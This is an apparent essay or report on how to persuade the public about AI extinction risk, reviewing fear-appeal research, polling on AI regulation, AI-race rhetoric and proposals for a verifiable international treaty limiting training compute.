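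Some of the differences they found bear on AI. Fear appeals that asked people to do something once, such as getting vaccinated, had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for those that asked for a repeated behaviour. Writing to a senator is a single act, while campaigning for years is a repeated one. Messages that stressed both how bad the harm was and how likely it was to strike the reader averaged 0.39, those that stressed only how bad it was averaged 0.23, and those that stressed neither averaged 0.12. Extinction is already as bad as a harm can be, so this pattern suggests that people writing about AI should concentrate on why it might really happen.

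The audience may matter too. The average effect was 0.34 in the 145 of 248 samples made up of university students, and 0.14 in the 45 samples from the general population. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but an electorate is more like the general population than like university students. An effect of 0.14 would raise support for an AI pause from 48% to about 54%, and the share of people who write to a representative from 5% to just under 7%.

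### High fear against moderate fear

Only 21 of the 248 samples had three or more levels of depicted fear, meaning how frightening the researchers made the message. In these samples, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the people who saw the most frightening version with those who saw the middle one. The linear model predicts a positive difference, and the inverted-U model predicts a negative one. The average difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24, which supports neither model.

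One proposed reading of the data is that fear may work up to a maximum, so that a moderately frightening message gets the full benefit and adding more fear neither helps nor hurts. This is plausible, but the data are too weak to establish it. The interval for the effect of extra fear includes both a gain nearly as large as the average effect of a fear appeal and a loss large enough to cancel that effect.

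Results varied widely across the 21 samples, from d = −2.58 to 1.06. High fear did better than moderate fear in nine samples, worse in ten, and equally well in two. The lowest value comes from a group of 59 previously vaccinated people in a 1965 experiment by Leventhal and colleagues, apparently the same tetanus study that others cite as evidence for strong fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues converted odds ratios into d by dividing their logarithm by 1.81. If they did so here, −2.58 means that the odds of acting were about a hundred times lower in the high-fear group, which is hard to believe of any leaflet. Such values tend to appear when almost nobody in one small group acts. The simple average of the 21 values is −0.06, or +0.06 without this sample, and neither shows a clear difference between high and moderate fear.

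The meta-analysis of 21 samples leaves out the 1953 dental experiment but includes a paper that Janis and Feshbach published a year later, which separated anxious listeners from calmer ones. The more frightening message did slightly worse than the milder one among calmer people (d = −0.14) and considerably worse among anxious people (d = −0.68). If anxious people do turn away at lower levels of fear, a single curve would not describe everyone, and a warning could help with some readers and harm with others while the average effect stays near zero.

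One of the 21 results also counts against Witte's version of the turning point, which predicts that extra fear will make a message less persuasive to people who doubt the remedy. In a 1966 experiment by Godwin Chu, 225 people received messages that gave them little confidence in the remedy, and those who saw the high-fear version were far more persuaded than those who saw the moderate one (d = 1.06).

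### Frightening messages and frightened people

Tannenbaum and colleagues stress that they studied fear appeals, not fear. They coded how frightening each message was meant to be, and only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how frightened the audience became. In those samples, the messages had usually frightened people as intended, with a difference in felt fear of d = 1.00 between the groups. Their effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was much smaller, at d = 0.30.

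Without measuring how afraid people felt, researchers can't tell why high-fear and moderate-fear messages performed alike. The stronger message may have frightened people more without changing what they did, or it may have frightened them no more than the moderate one, as happened with the Air Force recruits. A campaigner would have reason to stop adding fear in the first case, but in the second she has not yet added any. Frightening messages can also make people angry or disgusted, and one of these emotions may account for some of the persuasion.

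Only about 70 of the 248 samples included any measure of what people did, often based on their own reports. People in about four in five samples answered on the same day they saw the message. Tannenbaum and colleagues reply that attitudes, intentions and behaviour moved closely together in the studies that measured all three, and that separate analyses gave consistent results. This is some reassurance about the direction of the effect, but little evidence of how long it lasts. For an AI law, people's support when a bill reaches a vote matters more than their support minutes after reading an article.

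More recent research has not filled the gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes to vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the 54 studies measured behaviour. Its researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and detected no difference in the share of each group that went on to get vaccinated.

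Road safety research shows the sharpest contrast between how much messages frighten people and how much they change behavior. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 people, most of whom saw or read about crashes and their victims. The messages made people much more afraid (a correlation of r = 0.64, equivalent to a d of about 1.7) but had no significant effect on driving (r = 0.03, a d of about 0.06).

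Eight of the 11 experiments that measured driving asked people only about their intentions, and the other three used a simulator or a video test of preferred speed, so the meta-analysis can't show that fear changes what drivers say but not what they do. The fear and driving results also come largely from different people. Only four experiments measured fear, and two of those did not measure driving, so just 273 people answered questions on both. The meta-analysis does show that the messages hardly affected even drivers' stated intentions. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a similarly weak effect on driving (0.11 across 27 samples, with an interval that included zero). A driver has to decide to slow down on every trip, and fear appeals tend to do worse when they ask for a repeated behaviour.

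### The dispute over fear appeals

In 2018 Gerjo Kok and colleagues, including Peters and Ruiter, criticised the continued use of fear appeals in public health. According to Moussaoui and colleagues, Kok's group argued that people trust these messages because they intuitively believe that scaring people makes them change, and that the messages work only in very rare cases. Seven published comments followed, one of them co-written by Dolores Albarracín, who also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, whereas the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers them ineffective.

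Much of the disagreement comes from which experiments each review counts as evidence. Peters, Ruiter and Kok counted only studies of behaviour, and in the six that qualified, threat had an effect only when efficacy was high. Tannenbaum and colleagues also included studies of attitudes and intentions, and found a positive average effect (0.21) even for messages that did not mention efficacy. Many readers of those messages may already have known a remedy they trusted, which could also explain Bigsby and Albarracín's similar finding. If so, the two reviews' results are compatible, and Kok's "rare cases" are rare only if few audiences trust the remedy.

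The sides also compare fear appeals with different things. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared them with a milder message or none. Kok's group has long recommended alternatives to fear. Even if frightening messages don't backfire, their case holds if a different message would achieve more for the same money. An effect of d = 0.29 over a neutral leaflet doesn't rule that out.

Kok's objection is stronger for AI than for smoking or vaccination, because no remedy for AI has a comparable record of success. The 2015 average is best treated as an optimistic estimate of what a frightening warning about AI would achieve.

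### Dangers that people face together

Few of the experiments concern anything like AI catastrophe. In the meta-analysis, 13 samples dealt with environmental or social topics, and their average effect was 0.24 (interval 0.02 to 0.45). Bigsby and Albarracín's later figure for such topics was only 0.06. The difference may be partly because they looked at intentions and behaviour, while Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted attitudes. A frightening message could well change people's opinion of a policy more than their willingness to act on it.

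The nearest cases are a 1965 experiment by Fredric Powell and two that Anneloes Meijnders and colleagues published in 2001. Powell varied whether a frightening message threatened the listener, the listener's family or the whole nation. Meijnders and colleagues varied the strength of the arguments in messages about environmental risks in one experiment and about the risks of carbon dioxide emissions in the other. A study by Hass and colleagues dealt with the energy crisis of the 1970s, and one by Calantone and Warshaw with fear appeals in election campaigns.

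| Experiment | Version of the message | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell, 1965 | Threat to the listener | 28 | −0.52 |
| Powell, 1965 | Threat to the listener's family | 28 | 0.84 |
| Powell, 1965 | Threat to the nation | 24 | 0.01 |
| Meijnders, 2001, environmental risks | Weak arguments | 54 | −0.27 |
| Meijnders, 2001, environmental risks | Strong arguments | 54 | 0.47 |
| Meijnders, 2001, carbon dioxide | Weak arguments | 40 | 0.46 |
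| Meijnders, 2001, carbon dioxide | Strong arguments | 40 | 0.47 |
| Hass, 1975, energy crisis | One version | 56 | 0.60 |
| Calantone and Warshaw, 1985, elections | One version | 180 | 0.96 |

Extinction would kill the listener, the family and the nation at once, so a writer on AI can choose which of them to emphasise. Powell's results seem to favour emphasising the reader's children, but they are weak evidence for doing so. His listeners were all men, and he measured only their attitudes, on the day they heard the message. With 24 people, the result for the nation is compatible with any true effect from about −0.8 to +0.8, so it does not show that threats to the nation are ineffective. The finding that a threat to the listener backfired also conflicts with the larger pool, where messages that stressed the reader's own risk did comparatively well.

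In the experiment on environmental risks, the frightening message helped when the arguments were strong and did slight harm when they were weak, so fear may make people more sensitive to the quality of an argument. If that were true of AI, a vivid warning with weak arguments would be worse than a dull one with the same arguments. But the experiment on carbon dioxide did not show this pattern, and with about 20 people in each group, neither study could detect it reliably.

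The largest effect, 0.96, is for the election study, which also comes closest to politics. Calantone and Warshaw measured their outcome within a day, so it was probably a choice people made in the experiment, not a vote in a real election. The message also included an efficacy statement. In an election the remedy is to vote for the other candidate, which is easier to describe than a way to make AI safe.

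None of these experiments compared three levels of fear, so they can't show the shape of the curve for shared dangers. The effect of fear is also harder to isolate in messages about AI. Janis and Feshbach changed how vividly they described tooth decay and kept the disease the same, whereas campaigners who want a less frightening message about AI often change the danger itself, for example from extinction to job losses or fraud. If people then respond better, it could be because they were less afraid or because they find job losses easier to believe.

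A direct test would tell every group the same claim, for instance that AI could cause human extinction, and ask them all to take the same action, such as writing to their senator in support of independent safety testing. One group would read the claim in a single sentence, another would read a factual account of how extinction might happen, and a third would watch a film of it happening. The researchers would measure how frightened each group became and, some weeks later, how many people had written. They would need about 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between two groups. The moderate-fear groups in all 21 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could use to compare high with moderate fear contained 1,626 people in total.

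## What people think can be done, and whether naming a solution helps

In the health experiments, persuading frightened people that a remedy works did more than frightening them further. That looks like a reason to name a solution in every warning about AI, though naming one may not be enough. A warning can name a policy, such as a treaty, without telling readers how they could help bring it about, or ask them to write to a senator without giving them any reason to trust the policy.

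### Four beliefs about a collective remedy

Suppose an email about the danger of human extinction from AI asks a teacher in Kansas to write to her senator. It wants her to support a treaty under which the United States and China would stop building superintelligence and inspect each other's data centres. If her only reason to write is to help prevent extinction, she needs to believe that the treaty would work, that her government would adopt it, that people acting together could bring that about, and that she can contribute.

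| Belief | What the teacher thinks | What might change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| The policy would work | Yes, because inspectors could find any data centre big enough to matter | Nothing needed |
| Government would adopt it | Not as things stand, because two-thirds of the Senate would have to agree | Names of senators who already support it |
| A group could win it | Perhaps, if millions of people demanded it | An earlier campaign that won a treaty |
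| I can contribute | She can write the letter but doubts that anyone will read it | An account of how senators' offices count their mail |

If a reader already accepts that the treaty is good and that writing a letter takes two minutes, repeating those points in an email gives her nothing new. She needs evidence about the Senate and about what happens to letters.

Confidence that the government will adopt a policy is an unusual kind of efficacy, because more of it doesn't always give a person more reason to act. Suppose the teacher thinks the treaty would halve the danger, and that the Senate has a 5% chance of ratifying it without a public campaign and a 25% chance with one. The campaign raises the chance of ratification by 20 percentage points, so it lowers the danger by a tenth. If she then hears that the chances are 90% without a campaign and 95% with one, she will be much more confident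 of adoption, but the campaign will lower the danger by only a fortieth. She has the most reason to support the campaign when she thinks the Senate is undecided. This problem doesn't arise with sunscreen, because sunbathers decide for themselves whether to use it.

People can also act without these beliefs. Many citizens vote even though they know a single vote almost never decides an election, and the teacher might write because she is angry or thinks it is her duty. The four beliefs explain why someone who takes the danger seriously may still find a letter pointless, but a campaigner can't assume that people who lack one of them will do nothing.

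### What polls show about trust and control

Pollsters usually ask whether people want a policy, not whether they think it would prevent a catastrophe. The best recent evidence on what Americans want comes from the AI Policy Institute, which commissions polls on AI. In its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters polled in June preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban, with negligible differences between the parties. Most questions set each option against the strongest objection to it, and support for oversight held up when the pollsters changed the wording. People who still choose safeguards after hearing the case against them probably mean it. But they may want safeguards only as better than nothing, so the poll does not show that they think safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

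An April 2023 poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities gives an idea of how much an objection matters. Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a pause on some AI research and mentioned that some technology leaders disagreed with it. The pause had 51% support, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's versions of the question. Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording explains the gap. That may be right, but one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still got 60%. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, so licensing AI was already more popular than a pause.

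In most surveys, the closest measure of whether people believe government would adopt a good policy is their trust in government, and its effect on support for regulation is unclear. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that trust in government did not predict support for regulating AI. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, as were people who knew more about it. By contrast, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found in a 2023 American survey that people who trusted the government more were more in favour of slowing or banning advanced AI.

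The questions differ enough to explain some of this. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", and a person can agree that it does while distrusting the politicians who would write the rules. Slowing or banning a technology gives a government more power, so trust may matter more for support of those policies. Trusting a government to regulate well is also different from expecting it to regulate at all. The Kansas teacher, for example, might trust her senators' competence and still expect them to vote no.

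What people think of the rules already proposed may matter too. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough.

The seven-country survey's results on treaties are discouraging. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of invented proposals and varied whether each put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. International rules had an advantage about a quarter as large, but not in the United States or China, whose agreement an AI treaty would most need. Americans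 showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The proposals concerned AI at work, in policing and in war. People might answer differently about extinction, against which a purely national law would be less effective.

Amodei called for voluntary action by AI companies in September 2026, but many people distrust those companies. In the five-country Seismic survey of June 2025, 42% of people thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. The Quinnipiac poll suggests that Americans' opinion of the industry's leaders has not improved since.

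Trippenbach and colleagues also report a more general sense of powerlessness in the same survey, with people seeing AI and technological change as something that happens to them. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected that fear with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. These people have self-efficacy, because they have found a remedy they can carry out alone. They haven't considered a collective one, so naming a policy might tell them something new. Individuals can't protect themselves from extinction in this way, so people who see no political remedy for it have no other.

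### The tetanus experiment

The best-known evidence for telling people exactly what to do comes from an experiment on Yale students. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, varied how frightening a message about tetanus was and whether it came with a specific plan for getting an injection. The plan was a campus map with the health centre marked, the hours when injections were available, and a request that students look through their week for a convenient time. Most of the students must already have known where the health centre was.

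The more frightening message gave students more favourable attitudes to the injection and stronger intentions to get it, but it did not lead more of them to go to the health centre. More students went if they had a plan, and later accounts usually give the figures as 28% with a plan and 3% without. Converted in the same way as the earlier results, the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations, larger than any average in the reviews of fear appeals. The Yale team also found that some fear was necessary for action, so a plan was not enough for students who had no reason to be worried.

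These percentages come from a small number of people. Tannenbaum's team recorded 59 people in what appears to be the same study. If the percentages refer to those 59, and about half of them had the plan, then about eight students with a plan got the injection, compared with one student without a plan. The direction of the result is believable, but the true effect could be much smaller.

Whether the level of fear matters once people have a plan is also less certain than the usual retelling suggests. Yarnold (2016), in *CTA vs. Not Chi-Square*, reanalysed the data with classification trees, which search for the divisions of a sample that best predict an outcome. He concluded that the original test was unsuitable for such data and had missed an interaction in which fear and a specific plan strengthen each other. Such a search can find accidental patterns in so few people, although Yarnold reports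 that his model held up when he checked it. Two other tetanus experiments by Leventhal's group, both from 1966, found that stronger fear did get more people vaccinated, according to the review of earlier work in Stern (1970), *Anticipated Efficacy and Difficulty of Action as Determinants of Reactions*.

Stern's own experiment tested how fear combines with belief in a remedy. He told people about the danger of exposure to white noise, in either a frightening or a mild version, and offered them a painkiller. Some read that it was 15% effective and others that it was 95% effective. Some would have to go without food and drink for one hour after taking it, and others for ten. People were more willing to take the pill if it worked better or required a shorter fast, and more fear also strengthened their intentions. These effects added up, without the interactions Stern expected. He also did not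 confirm his prediction that people with a poor remedy would play down the danger. In Peters and colleagues' pooled results, by contrast, fear helped only when efficacy was high, so researchers running an experiment on AI could reasonably expect either pattern.

The Yale plan helped students do something they already had reason to do. They presumably believed the injection worked, and they needed nobody else's agreement to get it. The equivalent for the Kansas teacher would be her senator's address, a draft letter and a date to send it by. These would help if she had meant to write and kept forgetting, but they would give her no reason to think the Senate might ratify a treaty.

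### From agreeing to signing

A recent experiment on political action supports that distinction. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI chatbots try to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic. People who agreed to sign had to enter their name and email address on a separate website, and only those who finished were counted as signing.

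The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. In the second study, the researchers compared eight strategies. The chatbot that helped people form a concrete plan for acting raised signing by 21.2 points. The chatbot that focused on facts about the issue changed opinions the most of any single approach but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A chatbot that combined all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

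These differences are much smaller than the 25-point gap at Yale between students with and without a plan. One reason may be that signing followed the conversation immediately, so nobody had time to forget. Every participant was also offered a specific act, whichever strategy the chatbot used, so the study can't show what naming an act adds to a message that names none. One of the eight strategies, "impact efficacy", apparently gave people reasons to think that a signature makes a difference. Its effect was between 16.2 and 20.6 points, smaller than the plan's and larger than the facts', and it seems to have worked about as well as most of the other strategies.

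The more important result for campaigners is that changing people's opinions was different from getting them to sign. Across 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, those that changed attitudes more did not tend to produce more signatures (r = 0.05). With only 15 points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.5, so the two may still be related. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

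If the same is true of AI, a message about why a treaty would work suits people who doubt that it would, and a prompt to write by Friday suits people who already want one. Most Americans who fear an AI catastrophe have taken no action, and many of them may belong to the second group. The study is a limited guide to them because its participants were paid to listen, signing takes little effort, and the researchers did not vary how threatening the problem seemed.

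### Tests of AI warnings

No published experiment appears to vary both how threatening AI seems and whether the message offers a remedy. Existing tests of AI messages leave out either the threat or the remedy, or lack a comparison.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages that described dangers without offering remedies. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers attribute this to extinction being abstract and remote from people's lives. Efficacy could explain the ranking just as well, since it is easier to imagine a law that protects children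 from chatbots than one that prevents extinction. Separating the two explanations would require testing whether the extinction messages rank higher with a remedy attached. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether even the top ones would make people act more than no message would.

The test that comes closest to pairing a warning with a policy is a small pilot from around early 2025, which Noah Wilson ran as a project for an AI safety course. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four three-minute texts and asked how it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation of AI. The texts presented experts' opinions, an explanation of how AI systems might pursue goals against human interests, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story in which people gradually lose control. About 80% said they had become more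 concerned, and about as many said they had become more supportive of regulation.

This evidence is too weak to confirm Wilson's claim that it is easy to influence people's views. He had no control group, and he asked people to judge their own change instead of measuring their opinions before and after. Someone who has just read an alarming text can easily guess the expected answer when asked whether it alarmed them. Twenty of the 100 people were Wilson's friends and relatives, who had extra reason to give that answer.

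Wilson describes an effect size of 0.228 for concern as a moderate shift, but the statistic (Cohen's f) measures how far apart the four groups' average scores were, not how reading a text compares with reading nothing. If four groups of 25 people all read the same text, chance alone would typically produce a value of about 0.18, and the value for support for regulation was 0.176. Wilson acknowledges that the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. The story of gradual loss of control scored highest, but the pilot gives little reason to think it would do so again. The text on experts' opinions mentioned an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but Wilson didn't vary this remedy separately.

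*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) improves on this by surveying the audience at a Harvard book talk before and after the event. It too lacks a comparison group, and people who go to a talk on AI and extinction are an unusual audience. The survey covered how likely they thought a catastrophe was, how confident they were and how high a priority it should be, but did not focus on whether they thought anything could be done.

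Campaign groups often report how many letters their supporters send to legislators. These counts record real behaviour, which most experiments don't, and a large number may impress a legislator. But they don't show how well a message works, because nobody knows how many senders would have written after a different message or a plain link. A campaign can easily find out by sending two versions of its email to random halves of its mailing list, although people on a mailing list mostly agree with the campaign already.

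### A four-group experiment

A better test would vary both threat and efficacy across four groups, as the influenza vaccine study *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot* did.

In an AI version, adults from the general population would read a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Two groups would read a mild warning and two a vivid one, with the same claim about how likely extinction is. In each pair, one group would also read a passage about a treaty and the other a neutral passage of the same length. The treaty passage would address all four beliefs by explaining how inspectors could check compliance, which legislators support the treaty, what earlier campaigns have achieved and what senators' offices do with letters. Everything in it would have to be true. Everyone would then rate their support for the treaty, their fear and each of the four beliefs, and get a link for writing to their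 senator. The researchers would record who wrote that day and over the following weeks.

The quantity of interest is the interaction, which is how much more the vivid warning raises support when people have a remedy. Suppose average support on a scale from 0 to 100 were as follows, with a standard deviation of 25.

| | Neutral passage | Treaty passage |
|---|---|---|
| Mild warning | 50 | 54 |
| Vivid warning | 50 | 61.75 |

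Vividness adds 7.75 points when the message includes the treaty passage and nothing when it doesn't, an interaction of 0.31 standard deviations. A stronger threat had the same size of effect in Peters and colleagues' health studies when efficacy was high.

The number of people needed follows from how much averages vary by chance. Measured in standard deviations, the average of a group of n people has a variance of 1/n. The interaction combines four such averages, so its variance is 4/n and its standard error is 2/√n. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 for the 80%). Then

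0.31 = 2.8 × 2/√n, so √n = 5.6/0.31 ≈ 18.1 and n ≈ 326.

That is about 330 people in each group, or 1,320 altogether. Comparing just two groups would take half as many people in each, so an experiment large enough to show which of two messages works better can still be too small to show an interaction.

There are good reasons to recruit more people. A treaty may add less to a warning than the health remedies did, and if the true interaction were half as large, the experiment would need four times as many people, about 1,300 in each group. The calculation also assumes that the outcome is measured on a rating scale, but writing a letter is a yes-or-no outcome, and few people do it. If 5% of people wrote in three of the groups and 9% in the group with both the vivid warning and the treaty passage, the researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect the difference.

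Comparing the two groups that read the neutral passage would also test the claim that a frightening warning without a remedy backfires. If the treaty passage worked, its effect on each of the four beliefs would suggest why but not prove it, since people who became more hopeful about the Senate may have been readier to write for other reasons. A follow-up could leave out one part of the passage at a time.

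Money is not the main obstacle. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 readers recruited online, about $1.60 each. At that rate, 1,320 people would cost about $2,100 and 4,400 about $6,900, though a representative sample and a second round of questions would cost more.

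## Claims that AI is inevitable or a race

Someone who gets an email about an AI treaty has probably also heard that a treaty is impossible. People who say this often combine three claims: that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone decides, that a rival such as China will build it if the United States stops, and that nobody could check whether countries were keeping an agreement. Each claim weakens a different belief, so a campaigner who answers only one may have no effect.

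The claim that AI is inevitable weakens collective efficacy, because if no decision affects the outcome, people can't change it by acting together. The claim that a rival will build AI anyway instead weakens response efficacy, the belief that the proposed action would avert the danger. Someone may be sure that voters could win a national pause and still oppose one because they expect China to carry on. A treaty that also bound China would meet that objection, so the rival claim by itself is a reason to want a treaty. The claim that a treaty can't be verified removes that reason. Senators who believe that inspectors couldn't detect cheating would not expect a treaty to avert the danger, so they have little reason to ratify it.

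The claim that AI is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with the claim that it is a race. A politician who says that the United States must stay ahead of China assumes that governments can speed AI up, and would need a further argument to show that they can't slow it down.

### Technologies that people held back

The case against inevitability is largely historical. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back because of worries about safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own experiments. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it, and a scientist who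 edited the genes of babies in China went to prison.

These cases refute the strict claim that people build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nobody expected a strep vaccine, for example, to bring military dominance, and in several cases regulators only slowed the work. Grace's list also includes nuclear weapons, which several countries have built, though most have not. Her point that people tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all may be more useful to campaigners.

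When politicians believe a pause is impossible, that belief can prevent one. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a 2026 study of the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently suggested AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," even though he had a vote in the legislature that could enact one.

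Developers can reason the same way. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to superintelligence because he believed it would happen without him. If several developers reason like this, each one that joins adds to the evidence that persuades the others.

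### Whether race talk makes itself true

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, examined the risks of both an actual AI race and talk of one, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They looked for other ways to describe AI that would encourage countries to cooperate. In a later paper, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that the race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He wrote that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that Chinese officials and companies don't describe AI that way. He thinks the real race is among companies based mostly in the United States, some of which gain investment or lighter regulation from fear of China.

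Talk of an AI race could bring one about in two ways. Chinese leaders who hear that America is racing for dominance may decide that they have to race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises this danger but finds no obvious sign that China is trying to win such a race. Within the United States, politicians can use the race as a reason not to regulate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

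The rhetoric also has some basis in fact. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote in 2018 that it reflected real changes in strategy, with companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing that it aimed for global leadership. American officials seem to have believed in the race privately too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how the Biden administration came to fear that China would reach human-level AI first and tried to prevent this by restricting its access to chips. Nobody can observe what China would have done if American officials had never talked of a race, so the claim that such talk is self-fulfilling is plausible but hard to prove.

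If ÓhÉigeartaigh is right that the main competitors are American companies, Congress could slow most of the race by law. The time gained would depend on how far behind the Chinese companies are. Scher and colleagues, who favour an international halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A halt by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. The argument that a rival would catch up is therefore a serious objection to a national pause, though a six-month delay would still have some value.

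### When a country gains by racing

People can race even when racing is a mistake. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies pull in theirs, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities are competing, but the fastest one may not gain from it.

An invented example shows when it would. Suppose a government scores the world as it is at 0, reaching superintelligence first at +20 and its rival reaching it first at −20. If one country builds alone, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that strikes everyone. If both race, they take less care, so the chance rises to 20%, and each is equally likely to win. The government's expected score depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be.

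| What the two countries do | Catastrophe scored at −100 | Catastrophe scored at −300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival stops | +8 | −12 |
| It stops, the rival builds | −28 | −48 |
| Both build | −20 | −60 |

If a catastrophe is scored at −100, the government does better by building, whether or not the rival does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the AI companies' position. If a catastrophe is scored at −300, the government does better by stopping, whether or not the rival does. The better choice changes at −180, where a catastrophe is nine times as bad as losing to the rival. If the chances of catastrophe were 1% and 2% instead of 10% and 20%, it would change where a catastrophe is 99 times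 as bad.

People who disagree about whether there is "really" a race are partly disagreeing about how likely catastrophe is. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, and that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without such a race. Leaders who think the risk of catastrophe is tiny will disagree, and by their own estimates they are right to race.

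Warnings about AI can thus make the action they recommend work better, which health warnings can't. Frightening a smoker doesn't make quitting any better for his lungs, but convincing two governments that superintelligence could kill everyone would make a treaty between them easier to keep. Scher and colleagues rely on this effect when they predict that leaders would find the political will if they understood the danger. It depends on frightening people in power in both countries, so a campaigner who reaches only American voters has to hope that their fear spreads to leaders in both.

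### What Americans conclude from the race

Most Americans think there is a global AI competition and that their country should win it. In a Gallup poll, 85% agreed that there was a global competition for the most advanced AI, and 79% thought it important for the United States to have better AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found the public less eager when people could choose degrees of importance. In June 2026, 43% of 3,488 adults called American leadership extremely or very important. The share was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. In the same survey, 36% thought China was ahead, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure.

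Few of them conclude that speed must come before safety rules. Only 9% of Gallup's respondents would put speed ahead of rules on safety and data security. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. The wording of a question can make caution look even more popular, since hardly anyone opposes being careful. In Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), 80% chose a careful approach and 20% chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

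People who care about winning don't necessarily reject international control. RAND, an American research institute, surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025, and 72% rated US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that the survey also asked whom they would trust most to run increasingly capable AI, and that they preferred partnerships between countries or between government and business to the US government alone. But the most common answer was "none of the above", which means many respondents had no institution in mind.

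### Checking an agreement

The fullest answer to the verification claim is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers used several times that much for some well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need the coalition's approval and be monitored, while smaller runs would not be restricted.

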